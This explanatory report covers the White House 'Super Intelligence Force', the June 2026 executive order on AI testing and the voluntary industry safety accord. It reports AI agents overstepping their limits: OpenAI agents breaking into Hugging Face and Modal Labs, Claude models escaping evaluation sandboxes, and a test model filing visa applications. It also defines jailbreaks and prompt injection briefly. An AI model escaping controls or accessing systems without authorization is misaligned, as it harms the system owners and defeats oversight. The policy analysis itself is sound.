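# The White House AI Task Force and Its 120-Day Mandate

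## Why the White House set up an AI task force

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force coordinates federal agencies' work on AI and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Its assignment includes how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and how agencies respond. It must also prevent regulation that would stifle the industry. As of early December 2026, it has not reported.

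By October, the Trump administration already had a voluntary scheme for testing AI models before release, plans for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and a testing center in the Commerce Department. Several AI models got out of control over the summer of 2026, but as far as the public record shows, none of these measures required AI companies to tell the government when that happened.

### The terms

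A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One example is Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and attack unknown software flaws on its own. An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, often over many steps. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

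A breach is unauthorized access to a computer system or data. For example, a thief might log in to a hospital's network with a stolen password and copy patient records. AI developers can also suffer breaches.

A jailbreak is an input that a person writes to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A user might ask a chatbot to play a chemist in a novel, hoping that the character will reveal a recipe for a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as white text on a white web page telling the agent to forward its user's email to a stranger. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually a victim in a prompt injection. An agent can also overstep its limits without any attacker, and that possibility was a major reason the White House set up the task force.

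Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, whereas AI companies usually use it for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained Trump's usage to readers of the military news site Defense One on 22 September. On 29 September, Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

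*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence," which borrows the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that, for human-defined objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An email spam filter plausibly meets this definition, so "Super Intelligence" in a White House document does not necessarily refer to machines smarter than people.

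Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition, so the legal wording may still change (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Usage is inconsistent for now. Giella found both terms on the same State Department web page in early December, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

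### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Trump began his second term by rescinding his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had included a form of collaborative testing before release. For most of the next year and a half, he kept the government out of regulating the technology. That became harder when Mythos arrived in spring 2026, because a model that can discover and exploit software flaws by itself is a problem for everyone who runs software, including the government.

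The first visible change came in May, when the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with AI developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the voluntary agreements let CAISI evaluate developers' models before public release and study them afterwards.

An executive order was supposed to follow the same month. Senior officials had approved a text, with input from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House called off the planned public signing at the last minute. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, had told the president that the industry feared for innovation and its ability to compete with China. The abandoned draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, while industry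 leaders reportedly wanted 14. The order Trump signed behind closed doors on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is the main federal framework the task force inherited. It is mostly about cybersecurity. Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer to take part. If several organizations use AI models to scan the same program for flaws, its maintainers may receive many overlapping reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that the flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first.

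In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), Atlantic Council expert Sara Ann Brackett called the decision to give this job to the Treasury puzzling. She wrote that two other agencies were already duplicating each other's work on software flaws and that the existing national database had a historically high backlog. Adding another agency without new money seemed to her more likely to confuse matters than to help.

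A more basic limitation for the task force is that the order sets up no channel for reporting incidents that have already happened, such as an agent breaking into a company's servers. The clearinghouse handles vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that somebody could exploit.

The order's other main provision concerns access to frontier models, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of how good a model is at hacking and related cyber tasks.
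2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the benchmark's threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the line becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

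Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners. Press accounts generally describe them as running up to the model's public release, which could be considerably later.

Every step is optional for developers. Trump also specified that the section must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Supporters saw this as the point of the order. Kit Conklin, another of the Atlantic Council experts, argued that voluntary testing lets Washington learn about the dangers without giving up its lead over China. Tess deBlanc-Knowles also thought the order promising, but she could easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process. She also expected confusion, because CAISI was already testing models' cyber capabilities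 and companies would now have two places to go.

Other doubts concern which models and risks the scheme covers. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. O'Brien pointed out that companies deploy their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. A review tied to release could miss those models, so he wanted the NSA to include them explicitly. His colleague Theo Bearman wanted the benchmark to extend beyond hacking to biological and chemical weapons, and to AI that speeds up AI research.

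Another concern is who does the testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters" after the agency lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under Trump.

Steven Tiell, also writing for the Atlantic Council, came closest to anticipating the task force's assignment. He wrote that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail at resolving liability, incident reporting, or procurement standards". He cited no cases for this sweeping claim, but the order's text supports him on incident reporting, since it does not require developers to report anything.

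### The unpublished testing framework

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to turn the provisions on frontier models into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that Trump's order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

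The next day, White House staff went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from across the administration would share the review work, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final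 form.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap if the worry is hacking, because a developer cannot take back a model that strangers have copied. The omission may have been a deliberate concession to open-source developers, but they had little chance to comment on it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left them out of the preview. By then a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published.

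On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It sought the framework for testing AI models, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The group describes the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within two weeks, the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The White House later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses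 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. It might include a sensible procedure for reporting problems during the 30 days, or no procedure at all. Anyone trying to work out what the task force should add has to rely on the June order and leaks.

### From the summer's incidents to 4 October

Meanwhile, AI agents were escaping their controls. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* linked the push for testing to a series of such incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into two other AI companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents involving its own models. These disclosures increased pressure on the White House to do more than test models before release.

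Trump's first step was to host top AI executives at the White House on 29 September. He said they had signed a voluntary safety accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself. According to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), he called the pact "morally binding" and was "very close" to naming an AI czar. The same day, he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Politico read the new name as an attempt to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on it. That seems fair, although the accord suggests that Trump also felt some need to answer those calls.

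The czar would head a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in a social media post on Sunday, 4 October. According to the post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal agencies' work so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans.

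Clayton, who leads the task force, had his Senate confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence only in July. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups.

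The emphasis is on leading the world, with protection second. The passages the two news organizations reported do not mention incidents, testing or the summer's disclosures. They also do not explain how the task force would relate to the clearinghouse, the August framework or the Commerce Department's testing center, although someone coordinating federal AI policy would presumably have to deal with all of them. The center's position has since become less clear. By November it had a new name with "Super Intelligence" in it, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

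The largest omission is that neither news report mentions a budget or any new legal authority, and a social media post could not have created much legal authority. A president can tell federal agencies to work together, but the government generally needs a law to make a private company hand over information or delay a product. The June order also disclaimed any licensing power over new models. The task force's leverage over companies therefore depends largely on the powers its members' agencies already have. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can investigate businesses for unfair or deceptive practices, while Kupor's office has no comparable power over AI developers.

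## What the charter asks for and who does the work

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, at its first official meeting. The White House does not appear to have published the full text, so outsiders have relied on an official summary of the meeting, a few passages that reached the press, and Clayton's comments to reporters. Clayton had described the assignment to the Wall Street Journal by 3 October, before the charter was adopted, so the final wording may differ from his description.

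Going by these accounts, the task force has six duties:

1. Report on the risks and opportunities of AI.
2. Determine the federal government's responsibility.
3. Review the existing channels for reporting AI incidents.
4. Plan responses to AI-enabled threats.
5. Improve the government's capacity to respond, using existing authorities, meaning powers that agencies already hold under current law.
6. Prevent overregulation and regulatory capture. Capture is a situation in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for example by keeping out rivals.

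The charter probably gives the task force no new power over companies. When Trump announced the task force, he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) mentions none in its account of the first meeting.

### What would satisfy each duty

Only the report on risks and opportunities clearly has to be a document. The task force must complete it within 120 days, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). A short report, a classified one, or a long list of possible benefits and harms would all meet that description. To be useful, the report would have to rank the risks and give enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the ranking. The opportunities could easily get less attention. The president's science advisers are preparing a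 study of the risks, but none of the assignments made on 15 October is clearly about opportunities, unless the work on jobs and the economy counts. This is a little surprising, because the task force's announced purpose is to keep the country in the lead.

The duty to determine the federal government's responsibility is less clear. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes the phrase from the Wall Street Journal's report. The phrase could mean anything from a general statement that Washington should handle national security to a detailed division of labor.

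The detailed version would be much more useful. Suppose an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and gets into a hospital chain's network. Somebody in the government has to take the developer's call, somebody has to warn other hospitals, and somebody has to decide whether the developer broke the law. A good answer would list the agency responsible for each job and the jobs the government is leaving to companies, courts or the states. The task force can't "determine" all of this itself. The president can move some work between agencies, but Congress decides what powers and money they have, so part of the answer will have to be a recommendation.

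The review of reporting channels would naturally produce an inventory of which agencies now accept reports, from whom, about what kinds of events and how quickly. A simple test of the inventory is whether reviewers can say which officials heard about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, when they heard, and from which of the three companies. If reviewers can't say this about such a well-known case, they have probably described only how the channels are supposed to work.

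According to the White House summary that Reuters quotes, Michael is to both review and develop ways for AI companies to send "early warnings and systemized notifications". Developing them requires more than an inventory, so there should be at least a draft of a new procedure by February.

If an attacker's AI agents are moving through several water utilities at once in the middle of the night, the officials on duty need a response plan that tells them who is in charge and whom to call at the company whose model the attacker is using. That company might be able to shut down the attacker's account. A plan that depends on developers' cooperation would be little help against an attacker running an open model on private hardware, because there would be no account to shut down. The phrase "AI-enabled threats" also covers more than cyberattacks. The science advisers' study includes biosecurity,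 so a plan for hacking alone would leave out a danger that the task force itself has singled out. An exercise with the agencies and a few companies would be better evidence of readiness than the plan itself.

Improving response capacity requires hiring, moving or training people, or signing agreements between agencies. The restriction to existing authorities has an advantage, because officials do not need to wait for Congress. They can also build on earlier work under the June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which gave Kupor's personnel office 60 days to expand hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force program. The order also directed the White House budget office to look for grant money for people developing AI tools that detect software flaws.

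One possible measure of progress is how many more people can investigate an AI incident in February than could in October. Without a new budget, much of any increase may come from reassigning staff, which helps only if their old jobs mattered less. CISA probably has few people to spare after its heavy losses.

Clayton told the Journal that the task force would prevent overregulation while assessing risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). This is an odd duty to give a group with a deadline, since doing nothing would seem to satisfy it. "Overregulation" can mean any rule that somebody dislikes unless there is a test for it, so the task force's best product would be a stated test for new rules, such as whether a small developer could afford to comply and whether a cheaper rule would catch the same incidents.

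Regulatory capture needs a different safeguard. Large developers might welcome an expensive reporting rule that their smaller rivals can't afford, but they might also help write a rule so weak that it changes nothing. Cutting regulation would fix the first problem but make the second worse. Outsiders can check for capture only if they know which companies the task force met and what those companies asked for. The White House went through the text of its August testing framework with large AI companies but kept it from the public. If the task force does the same, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has met this duty.

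### What the known duties leave out

The six duties do not include reviewing new models before release or setting safety standards for them. The voluntary scheme in the June order still covers pre-release review.

This may just be a sensible division of labor, with one group looking at models before release and another dealing with what goes wrong afterwards. The groups overlap somewhat, since the secretaries of the Treasury and defense, whose departments share responsibility for the testing framework, also belong to the task force.

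But this division leaves a gap, because none of the task force's reported duties clearly calls for it to make the model reviewers and the people handling incidents share information. If a model passed its review and broke into a company's servers a month later, the reviewers ought to find out, since their benchmark may have missed something, and the people handling the incident would want to see the test results. The task force could require this sharing without reviewing any models itself.

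Safety standards could still come in indirectly, through the science advisers' study. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects, and the advisers would find it hard to write about that without saying something about what counts as adequate control. But this would be advice, far from a standard that developers have to meet.

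### The people in charge

Clayton chairs the task force, and Ferguson, Michael and Kupor are its vice chairs. The other members, according to Ruberry, include the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former AI czar.

Some members of the task force outrank its leaders. Clayton chairs a group that includes the vice president, and Michael, one of the vice chairs, is a Pentagon under secretary who works for an ordinary member. The four leaders are probably supposed to do the work, with the senior members using their departments' influence to help when needed. This could work well if the secretaries take an interest, since they can order their own staff to carry out a decision. If they don't, Clayton has no obvious way to make them.

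As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and should be able to see the classified benchmark results. That helps with planning responses to foreign attackers, but it helps less with an American company whose agent has misbehaved, because the director does not regulate businesses. Clayton depends on Ferguson and the Justice Department for that. Reuters reported that Clayton told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing involving AI.

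Ruberry's list of members does not include the attorney general or the secretaries of commerce and homeland security. The list may be incomplete. If it is right, three departments important to this work have no seat: Justice, which would prosecute offenders; Commerce, which houses the center that tests AI models; and Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The Justice Department has since created its own task force on the misuse of AI. Formed in November, it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement and serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Commerce and Homeland Security could set up similar links.

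The task force gets outside advice through a risk study and consultation. Gold reports that it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, and Reuters reports that Sacks will lead a risk study. These are presumably the same project. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the task force as the coordinator of the government's dealings with AI companies and the other groups that Trump listed in the announcement.

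None of these groups has a reported seat or vote, and they are unlikely to have equal influence. AI companies have the technical information the task force needs, and they already meet with the government about the accord. A consumer group would have to be invited. To guard against capture, the task force could start by publishing a schedule of consultations and the written comments it receives.

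The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press. Such a direct reporting line should help when two agencies disagree over who does what. It also means the final report goes to the president first. The known duties do not include publishing the report or sending it to Congress, so the administration could meet the deadline without the public seeing anything.

### The assignments of 15 October

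At the first meeting, the leaders divided most of the work among three committees and a working group. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of the working group on the September accord. Clayton said on CNBC that the task force had set out how it will make sure companies implement the accord.

Michael's committee handles reporting and response. According to the White House summary, it is meant to help the government learn of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The wording suggests officials were thinking mainly of attackers, since people are behind most breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. An agent that oversteps its limits on its own would often have to fall under "other issues". Yet the first case to draw the task force's attention was apparently of that sort. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) identifies it as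 an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

That week the four leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The government has not yet set a deadline for notification, so companies can't be sure what counts as delayed. Setting one would presumably be a job for Michael's committee. Stan, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, says the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

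Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure, which covers services such as electricity, water and hospitals. This is the least obvious match of leader and committee, because Kupor's agency manages the federal workforce and doesn't protect power grids. Hiring more security specialists would help, but infrastructure operators usually deal with other departments, including Homeland Security, so the committee will need those departments' help to accomplish anything.

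Ferguson's assignment fits his job most closely. His committee on law enforcement and responsibility also covers consumer protection, which is the main business of the Federal Trade Commission. He runs the FTC, and it can bring cases itself. The Justice Department has created a new task force that should strengthen the committee further. This is the clearest development so far connected with any of the assignments, although it's not clear that Ferguson's committee had any part in the decision.

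| Task | Person or body in charge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing the accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Working group formed |
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael | Committee formed; no finished protocol reported |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Committee formed; no results reported |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Andrew Ferguson | Committee formed; Justice Department created a linked task force in November |
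| Study of AI risks | President's science advisers, led by David Sacks | Commissioned; no findings reported |
| Effects on jobs and the economy | No leader named; findings go to the Labor Department | No findings reported |
| Final report | The whole task force | Not delivered |

The assignments cover the six duties unevenly. Incident reporting has an owner and a fairly specific description, and law enforcement has agencies that can act. No reported assignment covers preventing regulatory capture or determining the government's responsibility. Those duties may be left for the whole group to settle at the end, but they are also the most likely to divide its members. A department that wants to keep its present role has reason to put off deciding who should do what.

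### When the 120 days end

It is not quite certain when the 120 days began. Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and it adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline is Friday, 12 February 2027 if the count starts from the charter, or Monday, 1 February if it starts from the announcement.

The evidence favors 12 February as the deadline. Gold reported that adopting the charter started the 120-day window. Stan gives the same account but credits Semafor, Gold's outlet, so it isn't independent confirmation. Reuters offers better support, reporting that, according to the White House summary, the first meeting formally established the group for 120 days. The reports from 3 and 4 October mention 120 days without saying when they begin. None of these accounts gives a calendar date for the deadline, and the charter's full text could set a different date. The absence of a report on 2 February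 would not by itself mean that it is late.

Under the later count, 51 days had passed by 5 December, leaving 69. The science advisers have less time, because the task force needs their study to finish its own report.

The White House summary suggests that the task force itself exists for only 120 days, so it may dissolve at about the time it reports. Unless Trump extends it, Michael's reporting system would need a permanent agency to run it, with staff to read what companies send in, and somebody would need to keep track of the accord. One of the more useful things the task force could do before 12 February is name the agencies that will take over.

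## The voluntary accord with AI companies and its deadlines

The accord that Clayton and Cairncross's working group has to carry out is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September. Press accounts use two names for it. Mascellino (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

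### What the companies promised

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four things:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developer intends) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
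2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

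Banks have organized risk management in much this way for years. Suppose an AI developer tests an agent's hacking skills in a sealed environment. The controls are the block on internet access and an alarm in case the block fails. The internal team checks that somebody responds to the alarm. An outside auditor might go through the logs of past tests looking for failures, while an outside evaluator might try to get the model out of the environment. The directors hear about the failures and ask what the company has done about them.

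This example resembles incidents from 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

The board committee could matter more than it seems. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. A committee that hears directly from the internal team can learn of such concerns even when executives in a hurry ignore them. The committee helps only if its directors understand what they hear and are willing to delay a product.

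Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But the accord's reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments involves sending anything to the government or the public, so outsiders would mostly have to take a company's word that its controls work. The promise about hacking is a partial exception, since the owner of a hacked system may notice the break-in and disclose it.

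The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them regardless.

### Who signed, and who didn't

Six companies signed the accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. xAI is part of Musk's SpaceX, so later White House statements list SpaceX instead.

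*AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, lists the same six companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The obvious absentees are Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models and rent computing power to other developers. Anthropic's commitments presumably cover a Claude model that a customer uses through Amazon, but Amazon has made no such commitments about its own models. No foreign developer has made them either, including the Chinese companies that make the best open models.

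Nvidia's signature probably matters less than the others. The company trains some models, but it makes most of its money selling chips, and the accord contains no commitments about them.

### "Nonbinding" and "morally binding"

A promise is generally legally binding if it is part of a contract or backed by a law or regulation. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. A company that never hires an auditor therefore doesn't break the law just by failing to keep its promise. The government can't fine the company for that, and the company can leave the accord without a penalty.

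The accord could still matter indirectly in court. Judges and juries deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at normal practice in its industry, and six developers have now signed a description of what they think a company like theirs should do. A plaintiff could cite that description against them, and OpenAI already faces a proposed class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

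Trump seems to have used "morally binding" to mean that the executives had given their word and that this should be enough. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also quotes the phrase "It's almost like a constitution" in its headline. The comparison is poor because courts enforce the Constitution, while the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more accurately as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

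Trump also gave a practical reason for self-policing. He told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the accord's external auditor would have trouble doing its job, which is more or less to do just that.

### The working group and the dates of 3 December

The September text had no deadlines, so for two months nobody could say a company was late. The working group's leaders have little formal power over the companies. Cairncross heads a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy, and neither he nor Clayton regulates AI developers. They can call the companies in, ask for dates and note which companies miss them.

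The task force got its first dates on 3 December. Its three vice chairs met with the six companies, as did Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the resulting commitments, which the White House published that evening:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
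|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes these as deadlines for "four central goals", which are the accord's four commitments. There are five entries because the internal controls have two deadlines, one for the plan and one for the standards.

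Semafor also judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It arguably does, a little, because a missed date is easy to see.

Some of the accord's deadlines are looser than they appear. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, so a company that tries but misses the date has still kept its promise. The December deadline applies only to hiring auditors, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work.

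The promise about hacking also changed slightly. In September the companies committed to stopping models from accessing systems in unintended ways, but the December statement uses the word "unexpected" instead. A developer may well expect a powerful agent to break out of a test sometimes, without intending it to. The change may just be loose drafting, but an auditor would need to know which word to use.

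The January deadlines fall 12 days before the task force's own likely deadline of 12 February, which leaves just enough time for its final report to list the companies that met them.

### Does securities law give the accord teeth?

Kupor, a former venture capitalist, disputes the complaint that nothing holds the companies to their word. He argues that outside audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law, which protects investors.

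The main rule here is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something important. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The speaker must also have meant to deceive or, in most courts, have been reckless. Investors who sue, unlike the commission, must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

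Suppose an auditor tells a listed company's board that its agents have escaped from tests three times and that the alarms failed each time. The next month, the company tells investors that independent auditors have confirmed its controls are effective. That statement is false, and the dated report to the board proves the directors knew it was. This is the best part of Kupor's argument, because without the audit the company could plausibly say it had made an honest mistake.

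The argument is much weaker, though, if the company says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Other rules require listed companies to disclose certain information, including major business risks, but no general rule requires them to publish a bad safety audit. The accord doesn't require it either, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to commission the audit and say as little as possible about it.

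A company that already warns investors about AI risks has a harder time staying silent when one of them occurs. In 2018, Google found that a software bug had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over that statement, because warning that something might happen can mislead people when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a company could mislead investors by warning that its agents "could" escape after its auditor has found that one did.

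How far this reaches depends on how a company raises money. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have been listed for years and talk to investors regularly. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for an initial public offering, where the law is even stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a material misstatement or a missing required fact in its registration statement, usually without proving intent to deceive. This may help explain why Anthropic's prospectus is so frank. Duball, citing Reuters, quotes its warning that the autonomous abilities of the company's models "could increase the potential for harm".

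Rule 10b-5 also covers the shares of private companies. The commission used antifraud law against the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018, although its shares had never traded on an exchange. But a private company files no quarterly reports, and much of what it tells investors is confidential. Class actions are also harder to bring, because investors in a private company generally have to show what each of them was told, while investors in a listed company can usually rely on the market price to show that a lie affected them all.

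The larger limitation is that securities law protects investors, not everyone an AI system might harm. If an AI agent wrecks a hospital's network, the hospital can't sue under Rule 10b-5 unless it also traded the developer's shares. And a company that truthfully tells investors its controls are poor complies with the rule without making anyone safer. Kupor is right that the audits create legal risk, but the risk comes mostly from lying about them. It gives companies a much stronger reason to be truthful about the audits than to fix the problems the auditors find.

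### Who chooses the auditors

Critics object that the companies choose their own auditors and can leave the accord whenever they like. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's company sells AI assurance, which gives her a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do the work.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so choice alone doesn't make an audit worthless. The difference is that financial auditors are closely regulated. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The law also barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than management, to hire them. Accountants also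 have detailed standards for what an audit must cover.

AI auditing has little of this so far. One auditor could read a developer's policies, another could spend a month attacking the same developer's test environments, and both could call the result an audit. A company that wanted an easy audit could look for an auditor willing to do one. It might also hire an accounting firm that understands internal controls but knows little about AI agents, or a small group of AI evaluators that depends on the company for most of its income.

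The accounting firm EY has already published advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which recommends more active oversight by boards. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Even people who like the approach don't regard it as finished, and Zuckerberg himself called it "a start".

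The administration's reply relies on trust and the threat of prosecution. Kupor points to securities law. Trump said that when people misuse frontier models, "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. The task force's leaders have also warned companies that they won't tolerate late notification or a failure to fix problems.

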